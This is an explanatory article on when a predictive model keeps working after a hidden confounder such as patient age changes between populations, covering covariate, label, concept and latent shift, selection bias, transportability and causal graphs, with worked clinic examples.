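# When a predictor still works after its hidden confounders have changed

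## Predictors, populations and variables that change between them

A predictive model estimates something people want to know about a case (the label, Y) from what they can observe about it (the inputs, X). Developers fit the model to past cases for which they have both X and Y, and users then apply it to new cases for which they have only X. If the joint distribution of X and Y differs between the old and new cases, statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this dataset shift. Dataset shift can be harmless or can ruin a model, and the harmful shifts often start with a change in a variable that nobody recorded, such as the age or income of the people in the data. Whether a model still works after such a change depends first on how the hidden variable relates to X and Y, and only then on how large the change is.

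In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) trace the problem in medicine back to 1961, when Homer Warner implemented the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. The model then failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall followed this up at three sites, found similar failures and attributed them to differences in conditional probabilities between sites. About twenty years after Warner's work, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone would ever build a diagnosis engine from one site's data that worked at others.

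### Two clinics

Suppose a clinic measures the level of a substance in a patient's blood (X) to predict whether the patient has a certain disease (Y). It fits a model to the test results and eventual diagnoses of several thousand earlier patients, and the model does well on further patients at the same clinic. A clinic in another town then adopts the model. The new clinic uses the same test and laboratory, but its patients are older. Age group is the changed variable (U), and it is not one of the model's inputs. The original clinic's patients are the source population, and the new clinic's patients are the target population.

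Whether the doctors in the new town should trust the model depends on what it has estimated. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) states the usual aim of predictive modelling as estimating P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given input. In the clinic, this is the share of patients with a given test result who have the disease. An ideal predictor would output exactly these probabilities, and a doctor who needs a yes or a no can apply a threshold to them.

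The phrase "of all the patients" is the problem, because label probabilities depend on the population as well as the test. The source records mix the effects of human biology with the effects of who happens to attend that clinic, and even a model that fits the records perfectly has learned only these combined effects.

### Conditional independence and confounding

Castro and colleagues use sunlight to explain two ideas that matter throughout. Sunlight damages skin cells, and the damage can lead to skin cancer. Suppose sunlight has no other route to cancer. Then a doctor who already knows how badly a patient's skin cells are damaged learns nothing more about the risk of cancer by asking about holidays in the sun. Sunlight (A) and cancer (C) are conditionally independent given damage (B), in symbols

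A ⫫ C | B, which means P(C | A, B) = P(C | B)

for every combination of A and B that can occur. In the population at large, sunlight and cancer remain associated. The association disappears only among people with the same degree of damage.

Sunlight also raises vitamin D, so people with a lot of vitamin D tend to have more damaged skin. In this simplified picture, neither causes the other, and taking vitamin D supplements would not affect anyone's DNA. Sunlight is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so produces an association between them. In a predictive model, those two variables can be an input and the label the model has to predict.

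A confounder is not in itself a problem for pure prediction. Vitamin D levels predict skin damage because sun exposure raises both, and a model can use them. The problem arises when the model is used in a country where people get less sun. The biology is the same, but a high vitamin D level is more likely to come from diet, so skin damage is less likely at the same reading. Age is a similar confounder in the clinic if older patients have the disease more often and also, for unrelated reasons, have higher test results.

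### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers have mostly dealt with dataset shift by assuming that some piece of the joint distribution stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). Amos Storkey gives a medical example in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A model predicts the risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits, and then a ban on smoking in public changes those habits. Fewer people smoke heavily, but the risk for those who still do has not changed, so the model's prediction for a given smoking history remains correct. Storkey explicitly sets confounders aside to get this result. Castro and colleagues call the equivalent case in imaging "population shift" and also regard it as harmless in principle.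 A model too simple to represent P(Y | X) can still perform worse, however, and developers often reweight the training data to address this.

**Label shift** is the reverse case, in which P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Medical textbooks have long taught a version of it. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both as stable properties of the test, whereas the probability that someone who tests positive is ill depends on the prevalence of the disease. At the article's illustrative sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 16%, 54% of those who test positive have the disease when half the patients are ill, but only 11% do when a tenth are ill. Label shift therefore ordinarily changes P(Y | X) too, but anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct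 for this with Bayes' rule.

**Concept shift** means that P(Y | X) changes, for any reason. The simplest cause is a new definition of the label. Lasko and colleagues cite a sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, whose performance dropped at least in part because its testers defined sepsis more carefully. The same patient record could then get a different label. When the mechanism behind a shift in labelling practice is unknown, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than the tedious work of recalibrating the labels or annotating cases again.

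### Latent shift

The new clinic doesn't fit any of these assumptions well. Its test results tend to be higher, its patients are ill more often, and a given result may well mean something different there. Yet all these differences arise only because the clinic sees a different mix of patients.

Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies*, proposed an assumption for this situation and called it latent shift. The distribution of U differs between source and target, while everything given U stays the same:

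P(U) changes; P(X, Y | U) does not.

In the clinic example, one town has more 75-year-olds than the other, but a 75-year-old has the same chances of illness, and of each test result, in both.

So modest a difference can disturb everything that a researcher observes, because every distribution that leaves out U is an average over the values of U:

P(X) = Σᵤ P(X | U = u) · P(U = u)

P(Y) = Σᵤ P(Y | U = u) · P(U = u)

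P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X)

The first factor in each sum is assumed to be the same at both clinics, but the second is a weight that changes. More weight on older patients raises P(X), because their results run higher, and P(Y), because they are ill more often. In the last line, the weights are the age mix among patients with a given result, so the average changes with them whenever that result goes with a different rate of disease at different ages. Suppose 60% of younger patients with a raised result have the disease but only 20% of older ones do, since many healthy older people have raised levels anyway. If older patients make up a quarter of those with raised results at the original clinic and three quarters at the new one, the share with the disease falls from 50% to 30%. A model that still predicts 50% is badly wrong, even though no individual's biology has changed.

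P(X | Y) is an average of the same kind. More of the new clinic's healthy patients are old, so more of its healthy patients have raised results, and the test's specificity drops. The changes that mark covariate shift, label shift and concept shift therefore arrive together. (Only the changes, strictly speaking. Covariate shift in the proper sense requires P(Y | X) to stay fixed, and that is just what has failed.)

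Something close to this happens with D-dimer, a blood test that doctors use to rule out a clot in the lungs. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* found a strong positive correlation between age and D-dimer level, in line with earlier evidence that the level rises naturally with age and produces more false positives in older people. Many doctors therefore adjust the cutoff for patients over 50, replacing the standard 500 μg/L with ten times the patient's age, so that a reading of 700 is positive at 60 and negative at 80. According to *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, a retrospective validation found that this raised the share of negative results among patients over 80 from 9% to 21%, with no false negatives. These figures show that a reading that would worry a doctor in a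 younger patient can be safe to dismiss in an old one, though they do not measure how far P(Y | X) differs between age groups.

Age is an easy case because hospitals record it. Kusner and colleagues consider harder variables such as income, which affects both how doctors diagnose a patient, and hence P(Y | X), and how often the patient can get to hospital for treatment, and hence P(X | Y). Lasko and colleagues, writing from the clinical side, similarly argue that differences in a disease's prevalence between places are really differences in the prevalence of its causes, which for heart attacks include diet, exercise, genetics and exposure to medication. They add that many conditions are unions of subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a change in the mix can even improve a model's performance at a new site.

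If causes vary, sensitivity and specificity may not be as stable as textbooks assume. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a case where people count as ill when an underlying trait exceeds a threshold, and prevalence falls because the trait's average falls. Sensitivity then drops and specificity rises, with variations of 30%. Prevalence and P(X | Y) change together because both depend on the trait. *Foundational Statistical Principles* mentions in a parenthesis that this can happen, but leaves it for more advanced treatments.

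A model for judging breast masses on scans is a hard test of the latent-shift assumption. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that the model performed worse outside Duke University, where the test set had 36 malignant cases out of 78. Patients at Emory University were younger, and 27 of 103 cases there were malignant. In a dataset from iCAD, patients were older, and 447 of 449 cases were malignant. Age might explain some of the gap between Duke and Emory, but it cannot plausibly explain the iCAD proportion, which must largely reflect how those cases got into the dataset. If U is age alone, P(X, Y | U) has surely changed, which violates the assumption. Adding more to U, such as the referral route or the selection rule, can always rescue the assumption, but it makes U harder to name and even harder to measure.

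### Where the question came from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in a paper published in 2000. In a comment at the end of the 2009 volume, he recalls that he thought of it for the paper's title, and that he concluded it was not self-explanatory when a colleague later had to ask what it meant. He adds that statisticians had long known that the way they sample a population can distort the sample, and he regards covariate shift as an especially simple form of that problem.

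By 2009 there were enough varieties for Storkey to sort them, with a causal diagram for each. He distinguished six.

| Kind of shift | What differs between source and target |
|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | Only the distribution of the inputs |
| Prior probability shift | Only the distribution of the label (label shift under another name) |
| Sample selection bias | An unknown process has rejected some of the cases |
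| Imbalanced data | The modeller has altered the balance of classes on purpose, for convenience |
| Domain shift | The measurement, for instance its units or the lighting of a photograph |
| Source component shift | The proportions in which several sources contribute to the data |

He thought source component shift might be the most common shift of all, though he supports this with examples rather than a count. In one example, a shop's goods come from several factories in proportions that depend on its supply chain. In another, traffic on a university network changes as different groups of students come and go. In one variety, which he calls mixture component shift, each case comes from one of several unknown sources. The distribution of X and Y within each source stays the same, and only the proportions of the sources change. This is latent shift with the source as U, and he described it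 thirteen years before Kusner and colleagues named it.

In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) describe latent shift as a direct generalisation of both covariate and label shift. If U affects Y only through X, the result is covariate shift; if U affects X only through Y, it is label shift. They focus on the remaining cases, where U acts on X and Y separately and neither standard correction gives the right answer.

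Storkey also warned that any model with excellent test results may no longer be valid once something shifts. In a population that does not change, a model of P(Y | X) can predict well whatever process produced the data, because different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution. Its success is therefore no evidence about which structure is true, and the structure matters after a shift. He wrote that in most realistic situations, a practitioner would be negligent not to check a model in the environment where it will be used before deploying it.

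Storkey put one part of this too strongly. He says that if the true causal structure does not run from inputs to label, a change in some latent variable U will change P(Y | X). It often will, but not if Y is independent of U given X. His own chapter gives an example, in which the sources in a mixture occupy separate regions of X, so there is no mixing at any given input to confuse the prediction. Suppose that every high result at the clinic came from an older patient and every low one from a younger patient. The result would then identify the patient's age group, so changing the number of older patients would not change what any particular result meant.

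## The sufficient condition and its converse

A test result that gives away the patient's age is an extreme case. Label probabilities stay fixed under a much weaker requirement, namely that older and younger patients with the same result are ill equally often. This is the independence condition:

Y ⫫ U | X, which means P(Y | X, U) = P(Y | X).

Older patients can still be ill much more often than younger ones, provided that their results are correspondingly higher and reflect the whole difference in illness.

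### The target as a reweighted source

Here p denotes probabilities in the source and q denotes probabilities in the target, while x, y and u are particular values of the three variables. The new clinic needs q(y | x). Kusner and colleagues expressed it in terms of the source in a few lines, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the same derivation later in 2022.

Start from the average over age groups, written for the target:

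q(y | x) = Σᵤ q(y | x, u) · q(u | x)

Latent shift keeps the first factor the same in both populations, so q(y | x, u) = p(y | x, u).

The age mix q(u | x) does change, and Bayes' rule turns it around:

q(u | x) = q(x | u) · q(u) / q(x) = p(x | u) · q(u) / q(x)

The second equality uses latent shift again. One more application of Bayes' rule, this time in the source, replaces p(x | u) with p(u | x) · p(x) / p(u). Putting the pieces together gives

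q(y | x) = [p(x) / q(x)] · Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)

The factor in square brackets is the same for every label, so it only rescales the answer:

q(y | x) ∝ Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)

To get actual probabilities, divide the right-hand side by Σᵤ p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u), which makes them add up to one.

The sum weights each source patient with result x by q(u)/p(u), the share of their age group in the target divided by its share in the source. If older patients go from 50% to 90% of all patients, each older patient in the source counts 1.8 times and each younger one 0.2 times. This ratio is the only part of the sum that depends on the target.

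Kusner and colleagues require p(u) to be above zero wherever q(u) is, so that the ratio exists. If the new clinic treats children and the original clinic never did, reweighting the original clinic's records cannot make them represent those patients.

### Why independence is enough

Suppose the independence condition holds. Then p(y | x, u) is the same number, p(y | x), for every age, and it comes out of the sum:

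q(y | x) = p(y | x) · [Σᵤ p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)] / [Σᵤ p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)] = p(y | x)

It makes no difference whether the share of older patients rises from 50% to 51% or to 99% in the target, because averaging the same number with different weights gives the same result.

The condition also covers changes other than latent shift, which usually motivates it. The argument requires only that P(Y | X, U) be the same in both populations, so P(X | U) can differ. For example, older patients in the new town might have higher results than older patients in the original one, perhaps because they eat differently. The model remains correct as long as patients with a given result and age have the same chance of illness in both towns and, for a given result, that chance does not depend on age.

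P(Y | X) can stay the same while much else changes, as a small example shows. Suppose the test result is either raised (X = 1) or normal (X = 0), and patients are either older (U = 1) or younger (U = 0). In both clinics, 60% of older patients and 20% of younger patients have a raised result. Older patients make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. Raised results therefore increase from 40% to 56% of all results. The share of older patients increases from 75% to 96.4% among those with raised results, and from 33.3% to 81.8% among those with normal ones.

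In Table A the chance of illness depends on the result alone.

| Table A: share who are ill | Younger patients | Older patients | All patients, source | All patients, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given a raised result | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Given a normal result | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Nearly everything else differs at the new clinic. The share of patients who are ill rises from 38% to 49.2%. The test's sensitivity rises from 84.2% to 91.1%, and its specificity falls from 87.1% to 78.0%. Someone comparing the two clinics on these measures could easily conclude that the model needs fixing.

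Fixing it would do harm. Imagine a statistician who notices the higher prevalence, assumes label shift, and applies Bayes' rule with the original sensitivity and specificity and exactly the right new prevalence. The corrected model would put the chance of illness at 86.3% after a raised result and 14.9% after a normal one. The right answers are still 80% and 10%, which the model was giving before anyone touched it. In the terms of the usual classification this is covariate shift, produced by a change in a variable that is not among the inputs. (The model's average accuracy does slip a little, from 86% to 84.4%, since the easier normal results are now a smaller part of the whole.)

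### When the condition fails

Table B has the same test, patients and change in age. Only the chances of illness differ, because they now depend on age as well as on the test result.

| Table B: share who are ill | Younger patients | Older patients | All patients, source | All patients, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given a raised result | 60% | 90% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Given a normal result | 5% | 70% | 26.7% | 58.2% |

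The figure for normal results in the source is (1/3) · 0.7 + (2/3) · 0.05 = 0.267. In the target, where most people with normal results are older, it is 0.818 · 0.7 + 0.182 · 0.05 = 0.582.

The two rows move by very different amounts, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give an expression that accounts for it. If a developer wrongly treats latent shift as covariate shift, the error in the label probabilities is

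p(y | x) − q(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · [p(u | x) − q(u | x)]

With only two age groups, the size of the error equals the difference in illness rates between the groups times the change in the age mix, both at that result. For normal results, that is 65 percentage points times 0.485, or about 31.5 points. For raised results, it is 30 points times 0.214, or about 6.4 points. Collecting more records at the original clinic would not reduce either error, because the model's probabilities are already exactly right for that clinic.

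When a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient as ill, the old rule fails on patients with normal results. At the original clinic, the best rule is to treat patients with a raised result as ill and the rest as healthy. At the new clinic, most patients with a normal result are also ill, so the best rule is to treat everybody as ill, whatever the test result. The old rule is right for 77.0% of patients at the original clinic and 68.2% at the new one. A rule that used the same test result but had the new clinic's probabilities would be right for 75.4%. Outdated probabilities therefore account for 7.2 of the 8.8 percentage points lost. The other 1.6 are lost because the result is less informative among the new clinic's patients, and no rule based on the result alone could recover them. A doctor who also knew each patient's age could be right for 82.6%.

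Label probabilities can change without reversing a decision. In Table B, the chance of illness after a normal result exceeds 50% only when older patients make up more than nine elevenths (about 82%) of the clinic's patients. At 80%, the model would put that chance at 26.7% when the truth was 48.3%, but its yes-or-no decision would still be the best available. The model could still help a user who only needs the decision, but a doctor who relied on it to tell a patient that the risk is about one in four would be wrong. In *Binary classification under sample selection bias*, Hein (2008) points out that having the same best decisions in two populations is a much weaker requirement than having the same label probabilities.

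### The converse

So independence is enough. Whether it is also necessary depends on what the model has to survive.

Suppose the requirement is that P(Y | X) stay the same under *every* possible change in P(U). Then the condition is necessary, and the proof is short. Pick any age group u₀ that occurs in the source and any result x that patients of that age can have. Now imagine a target that consists entirely of that age group, so q(u₀) = 1. Every other term in the mixture formula vanishes, and what remains is

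q(y | x) = p(y | x, u₀)

But by assumption the label probabilities did not change under this shift either, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). Therefore p(y | x, u₀) = p(y | x). Since u₀ and x were arbitrary, the same holds for every age group and every result possible in that group, which is the independence condition.

A guarantee against all *small* changes in the mix requires exactly the same condition as a guarantee against all changes, so the condition is needed even if we exclude unrealistic targets, such as a clinic whose patients are all one age. Suppose the target is 99% a copy of the source and 1% extra patients from group u₀. At each result x, the target's label probabilities are then a weighted average of p(y | x) and p(y | x, u₀), with some positive weight on the latter. This average equals p(y | x) only if the two are already equal. The same holds with 0.001% in place of 1%. A small change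 does keep the error small, which may be enough in practice.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives a more general form of this result. It compares a larger set of inputs with a smaller set taken from it, and assumes that the label probabilities given the larger set do not change. The label probabilities given the smaller set then stay the same for every target whose inputs could all have occurred in the source if and only if the smaller set is "sufficient", meaning that it gives the same label probabilities as the larger set. If the larger set is X and U together and the smaller set is X alone, sufficiency is the independence condition. To prove necessity, Tasche also builds an artificial target, by restricting the source to cases in which a chosen event occurred. A clinic with patients of one age is an example of such a restriction. The general version also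 works when U is continuous, so that no exact value of U has positive probability. Unlike the latent-shift version, it allows the joint distribution of X and U to change in any way. Restricting the events in Tasche's proof to events about U alone gives the proof for latent shift.

### Changes that happen to do no harm

For one particular change in P(U), the condition is not necessary. Subtracting p(y | x) from the normalised mixture formula shows that the label probabilities at x survive a given change exactly when

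Σᵤ p(u | x) · [q(u) / p(u)] · [p(y | x, u) − p(y | x)] = 0

for every label y. Independence makes each term zero. The terms can also add up to zero without each being zero, and there are two ways in which this can come about.

One possibility is that the ratio q(u)/p(u) is the same for all ages that can produce the result x. Suppose a clinic has three age groups, and only the middle and oldest ever have a raised result. In the source, the young make up 60% of patients and the other two groups 20% each. In the target, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The middle and oldest groups' shares have both doubled, so the balance between them is the same, and a raised result still indicates the same chance of illness. This holds even if the oldest patients with raised results are ill far more often than the middle-aged ones. In that case, though, doubling only the oldest group's share would change the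 chance of illness given a raised result.

The other way is for the changes to cancel out. Suppose a test result is equally common in three age groups, and patients with that result are ill 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, from youngest to oldest. In a source population with age shares of 40%, 20% and 40%, a patient with the result has a 50% chance of being ill. The chance is also 50% in a target population with shares of 10%, 80% and 10%, because having fewer low-risk young patients exactly offsets having fewer high-risk old ones. If ten percentage points of the target population moved from the middle group to the oldest, the chance would rise to 53%.

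Alabdulmohsin and colleagues overlook this possibility when they write that the squared error from assuming covariate shift is non-zero whenever both P(X) and P(U) have changed. Their causal assumptions rule out the case in which Y is independent of U given X, so they can fairly disregard it. But the assumptions don't prevent different age groups from offsetting each other between one population and another. The oversight hardly matters in practice, since exact cancellation is a coincidence that nobody should plan around. It does affect how to interpret evidence, because if a model's label probabilities still hold at a second clinic, that does not show that the condition holds.

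The equation above is linear in the ratios q(u)/p(u), and the source already satisfies it. If k age groups can all produce the result x, then a predictor that still works at k − 1 new clinics forces every term to be zero, as long as the sets of ratios for those clinics and the source are linearly independent. With two groups, one change is enough, so the predictor in Table B could not have kept working by coincidence. With dozens of hidden groups, a handful of successful transfers can still leave dependence that the next population could reveal.

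### The same patients with coarser inputs

The condition applies to a particular set of inputs. Tasche's theorem implies that it can stop holding if a developer discards information from them, even when the discarded details look minor and U has no further connection to the label.

Suppose the clinic's laboratory reports results as normal, high or very high, and the chances of illness are 10%, 50% and 90% whatever the patient's age, so the independence condition holds. The model's developer then merges "high" and "very high" into "raised". Among younger patients with a raised result, a quarter had a very high reading, so 60% are ill. Among older ones, three quarters did, so 80% are ill. Age now helps predict illness because it indicates which of the two readings a patient is likely to have had. The merged model will therefore drift when the age mix changes, but the three-level model would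 not have.

In Tasche's continuous example, 30% of source cases are positive, and the input follows a bell curve centred at 1.5 for positives and at 0 for negatives. The target has a different input distribution but the same label probabilities at each exact input value. Tasche then keeps only whether the input is above or below a threshold, and uses the source's label probabilities on each side to estimate the share of positives in the target. He tries many thresholds, and the estimates differ from the true share. If an input is continuous and informative about the label, no two-valued summary of it can be sufficient. The same problem can affect "domain-invariant" representations, which are transformations of the inputs meant to look alike in source and target. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath had argued that such a transformation preserves label probabilities in general only if it is invertible.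 Tasche shows that this condition is too strict, because a transformation can discard anything that has no bearing on the label and still preserve those probabilities.

Doctors have good reasons to prefer short lists of inputs. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*, a paper on predicting patients' outcomes under a given treatment, notes that many clinical tools use a few easily obtained measurements, but the independence assumptions may require many more. A developer who believes the condition holds given everything in a patient's record can't therefore assume it holds given only the five items on a risk calculator.

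### Sample selection

The condition is older than the literature on latent shift. It came into machine learning through the practical problem that labeled cases are often not a random sample. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, gives the example of predicting a treatment's side effects when doctors decide who gets the treatment. Only treated patients have an outcome to learn from, but the model is supposed to work for patients in general.

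She describes this with a variable s that equals 1 if a case made it into the data and 0 if it did not. If s depends on neither x nor y, the data are a fair sample. If s depends only on the label, the result is a change in the proportions of the labels, for which corrections already existed. If s depends on both in an unrestricted way, she sees no hope of learning the mapping from the selected data alone. The remaining possibility is the one that she considers most important for classifiers:

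P(s | x, y) = P(s | x)

This is the independence condition with s in place of U. Selection may depend on the inputs, but among cases with the same inputs it does not depend on the label, so P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x).

Zadrozny illustrates the consequence with a classifier that uses Bayes' rule. When trained on the selected cases, the classifier gets P(x | y), P(y) and P(x) all wrong, but the errors cancel when it combines them, so P(y | x) is correct. Likewise, in Table A the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity all changed, but the chance of illness for each result did not. Zadrozny also fits a logistic curve to 1,000 artificial points and then to a selected subset with few points at low x, and the two curves are the same.

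She advises practitioners to make the condition true by including in x every variable that affects selection, even those with no direct effect on the outcome. In the treatment example, x would include everything about the patient that the doctors used to decide. Econometricians instead leave variables that only affect selection out of the model of y. James Heckman's work on selection bias, for which he won a Nobel prize, aims to estimate the parameters that describe how y really depends on x, and those variables are not part of that relationship. Zadrozny answers that someone who only wants good predictions need not care about the mechanism. She admits that the condition may not hold exactly in practice, but defends it as more realistic than the usual assumption of a random sample.

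Hein calls the same condition class-conditionally independent selection and notes that statisticians call it "missing at random" in work on missing data. His example is a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan but has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. If the bank based its approvals only on income and credit history, and both are inputs to the model, the condition holds by construction. If loan officers also used their impressions from an interview, and those impressions helped predict repayment, approved applicants are better risks than rejected applicants with the same income and credit history, and the condition fails.

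The bank's case differs from that of the two clinics. The original clinic had both younger and older patients, only in different proportions from the other clinic. In the bank's records everyone has s = 1, so the ratio q(s)/p(s) does not exist for rejected applicants and the bank cannot use the mixture formula. It must assume that rejected applicants resemble approved ones with the same inputs, and it has no outcomes for rejected applicants with which to check that assumption.

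*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives a counterexample showing that P(Y | X) can be impossible to recover without that assumption. To illustrate with numbers, in one world half of the people with each test result are ill, and a clinic records 90% of the ill but only 30% of the healthy. In another world, 75% of the people with each result are ill, and the clinic records ill and healthy people at the same rate. The records from the two worlds have identical distributions, with 75% of the recorded patients ill. The true P(Y | X) is 50% in the first world and 75% in the second, but a researcher can't tell which world the records came from, however many there are.

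They also prove a converse. Given only a causal diagram of how the data arose, a researcher can recover P(y | x) from the selected cases alone if and only if the diagram makes selection independent of Y given X. The condition is necessary in a slightly different sense from the one in the proof about age groups. That proof required a model to keep working under every change in a single known population, while this one requires a single method to give the right answer in every population that fits the diagram. In both settings, the answer can still be right by coincidence when the condition fails, but this isn't guaranteed.

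### Conditional transportability

Epidemiologists arrived at the condition while working on a practical problem. A health system wants to use a model built from a study that collected outcomes, but has no outcome data for its own patients, only other data about them. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) let S indicate whether a person belongs to the source or the target, and assume that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both. They also assume "positivity", which means that every combination of inputs in the target must be possible in the source. Together these assumptions imply that a correctly specified model of the source is also a correctly specified model of the target. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call the first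 assumption conditional transportability and write it as Y ⫫ S | X. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* that work of this kind still has no standard terminology, which makes it hard to choose search terms in advance.

The formula has the same form as the independence condition, but U describes the patient, such as by age, while S only labels where the patient came from. If the two populations differ only in the distribution of U, then independence from U implies independence from S, because once a patient's age is known, the clinic's name adds no information. The converse is false. In the cancellation example, the populations satisfied Y ⫫ S | X at the result in question, although age and illness were strongly related at that result.

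Conditional transportability is therefore the weaker assumption, and for a given pair of populations it is also very nearly the conclusion. Independence of Y from S given X means that the label probabilities given X are the same in both populations, which is what the user wanted to find out. Independence from U gives a reason to expect this, and a doctor can argue about that reason. She may know whether a reading of 700 means the same thing at 60 as at 80. She is less likely to have a view on whether being from the other hospital matters once all the test results are in, except by thinking about how the patients differ, which means thinking about U.

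Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh acknowledge that conditional transportability cannot be tested without outcomes from the target. They describe the assumption as uncertain and in some applications controversial, so they propose calculating how far conclusions would shift if it were false. Their example is the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which 2,099 people with stable heart disease were eligible for a randomised trial. Of these, 780 took part and 1,319 declined. If the participants are the source and those who declined are the target, the assumption means that two patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of each outcome, even though one agreed to be assigned a treatment at random and the other refused. There is reason to doubt this if people refuse for reasons connected with their health and the record does not include all of those reasons.

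## Which causal structures satisfy the condition

A doctor judging whether age still matters once she has a patient's test result will usually think about what age does to the body and what the disease does to the blood. Causal graphs turn this reasoning about causes into a check that other people can repeat and dispute.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The graph represents a structural causal model, a list of equations that make each variable a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and random noise. Drawing the graph doesn't require knowing these functions. The main assumptions are about which arrows to leave out. Leaving out an arrow from age to disease, for example, means assuming that age makes no difference to the disease among people who are alike in all the disease's parents.

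### Reading independence off a graph

A path is any route between two nodes along the arrows, regardless of their direction. The arrows on a path can meet at an intermediate node B in three ways.

| Structure | A and C without knowledge of B | A and C given B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Associated | Independent |
| Fork: A ← B → C | Associated | Independent |
| Collider: A → B ← C | Independent | Associated |

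Sunlight, skin damage and cancer form a chain. Sunlight also forms a fork with vitamin D and skin damage, which both depend on it. Colliders are less intuitive, and *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates them with two coins. The tosses are independent, but suppose a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails. Anyone who then sees heads on one coin knows the other landed tails. The report is a collider because it depends on both coins, and learning it makes the two tosses dependent.

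The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a chain or fork node on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects. If the inputs X block every path between U and Y, then Y ⫫ U | X in every distribution that the graph can produce. An open path allows dependence but doesn't guarantee it, since two effects might cancel exactly. Researchers usually assume that such coincidences don't happen, which is called faithfulness.

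### How a confounder can change harmlessly

If U is a direct cause of both X and Y, the arrow U → Y is itself a path. It has no node in the middle, so no input can block it, and the condition normally fails. But a confounder doesn't have to cause the label directly. If its influence on the label passes entirely through the inputs, a predictor can still work after the confounder changes.

Sunlight again makes a good example. Suppose 80% of people in sunny places have high vitamin D and 60% have damaged skin, against 20% and 10% elsewhere. Cancer develops in 20% of people with damaged skin and 2% of those without. If half the source population lives in sunny places, 11% of people with high vitamin D get cancer. If only a tenth of the target population does, the figure is 6.6%, so a model that uses vitamin D alone breaks. Now give the model skin damage as a second input. It predicts 20% for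 damaged skin and 2% otherwise, whatever the vitamin D level, and these figures are right in both populations. Sunlight still confounds vitamin D and cancer, but its only route to cancer passes through an input. (The record of skin damage must be detailed enough for this, since coarser inputs can break the condition.)

A confounder U can also change harmlessly if its value can be determined exactly from X, as in the clinic where every high result came from an older patient and every low one from a younger patient. The graph doesn't show this, because the arrow U → Y remains and the path is still open. The simplest way to arrange this is to record U and make it an input. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) treats this case as ordinary covariate shift, provided that only the distribution of the recorded context changes and the model takes that context as an input.

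Revealing U almost exactly may not be enough. Suppose half of the source patients are older, and a certain reading comes from a younger patient 95% of the time. If older patients become 90% of the population, the odds that this reading came from an older patient rise ninefold, which raises the probability from 5% to 32%. If age also affects the disease directly, the disease risk indicated by the reading can change a great deal.

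### Direct effects on the label, and labels that cause the inputs

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) formalizes the most common failure. If X and a confounder are both direct causes of Y, a change in the confounder's distribution can change P(Y | X), even though the probability of Y given *all* its direct causes stays fixed. A hidden cause of Y can have the same effect without being a confounder. For example, if X is a blood test result and an inherited risk of Y is unrelated to it, P(Y | X) still changes when the risk becomes more common.

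A less obvious failure occurs when the disease (Y) causes the test result (X) and U also affects the result, so that the graph is U → X ← Y. Suppose U is age, and a fifth of patients have the disease, whatever their age. The test is raised in 90% of ill patients, 10% of healthy younger patients and 50% of healthy older ones. Age alone doesn't predict illness, but among patients with a raised result, 69% of the younger ones are ill and only 31% of the older ones, because age is another likely explanation for an older patient's raised result. If the share of older patients rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of illness after a raised result falls from 43% to 33%. Doctors adjust the D-dimer cutoff for age for the same reason, because both clots and age raise the level.

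If the arrow between X and Y pointed the other way, the same change in U would be harmless.

| Causal graph | Are U and Y associated? | Are they still associated given the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| U → X → Y | Yes | No |
| U → X₁ and U → X₂ → Y, both inputs used | Yes | No |
| U → X → Y and U → Y | Yes | Yes |
| U → Y → X | Yes | Yes |
| U → X ← Y | No | Yes |
| U → Y → X and U → X | Yes | Yes |

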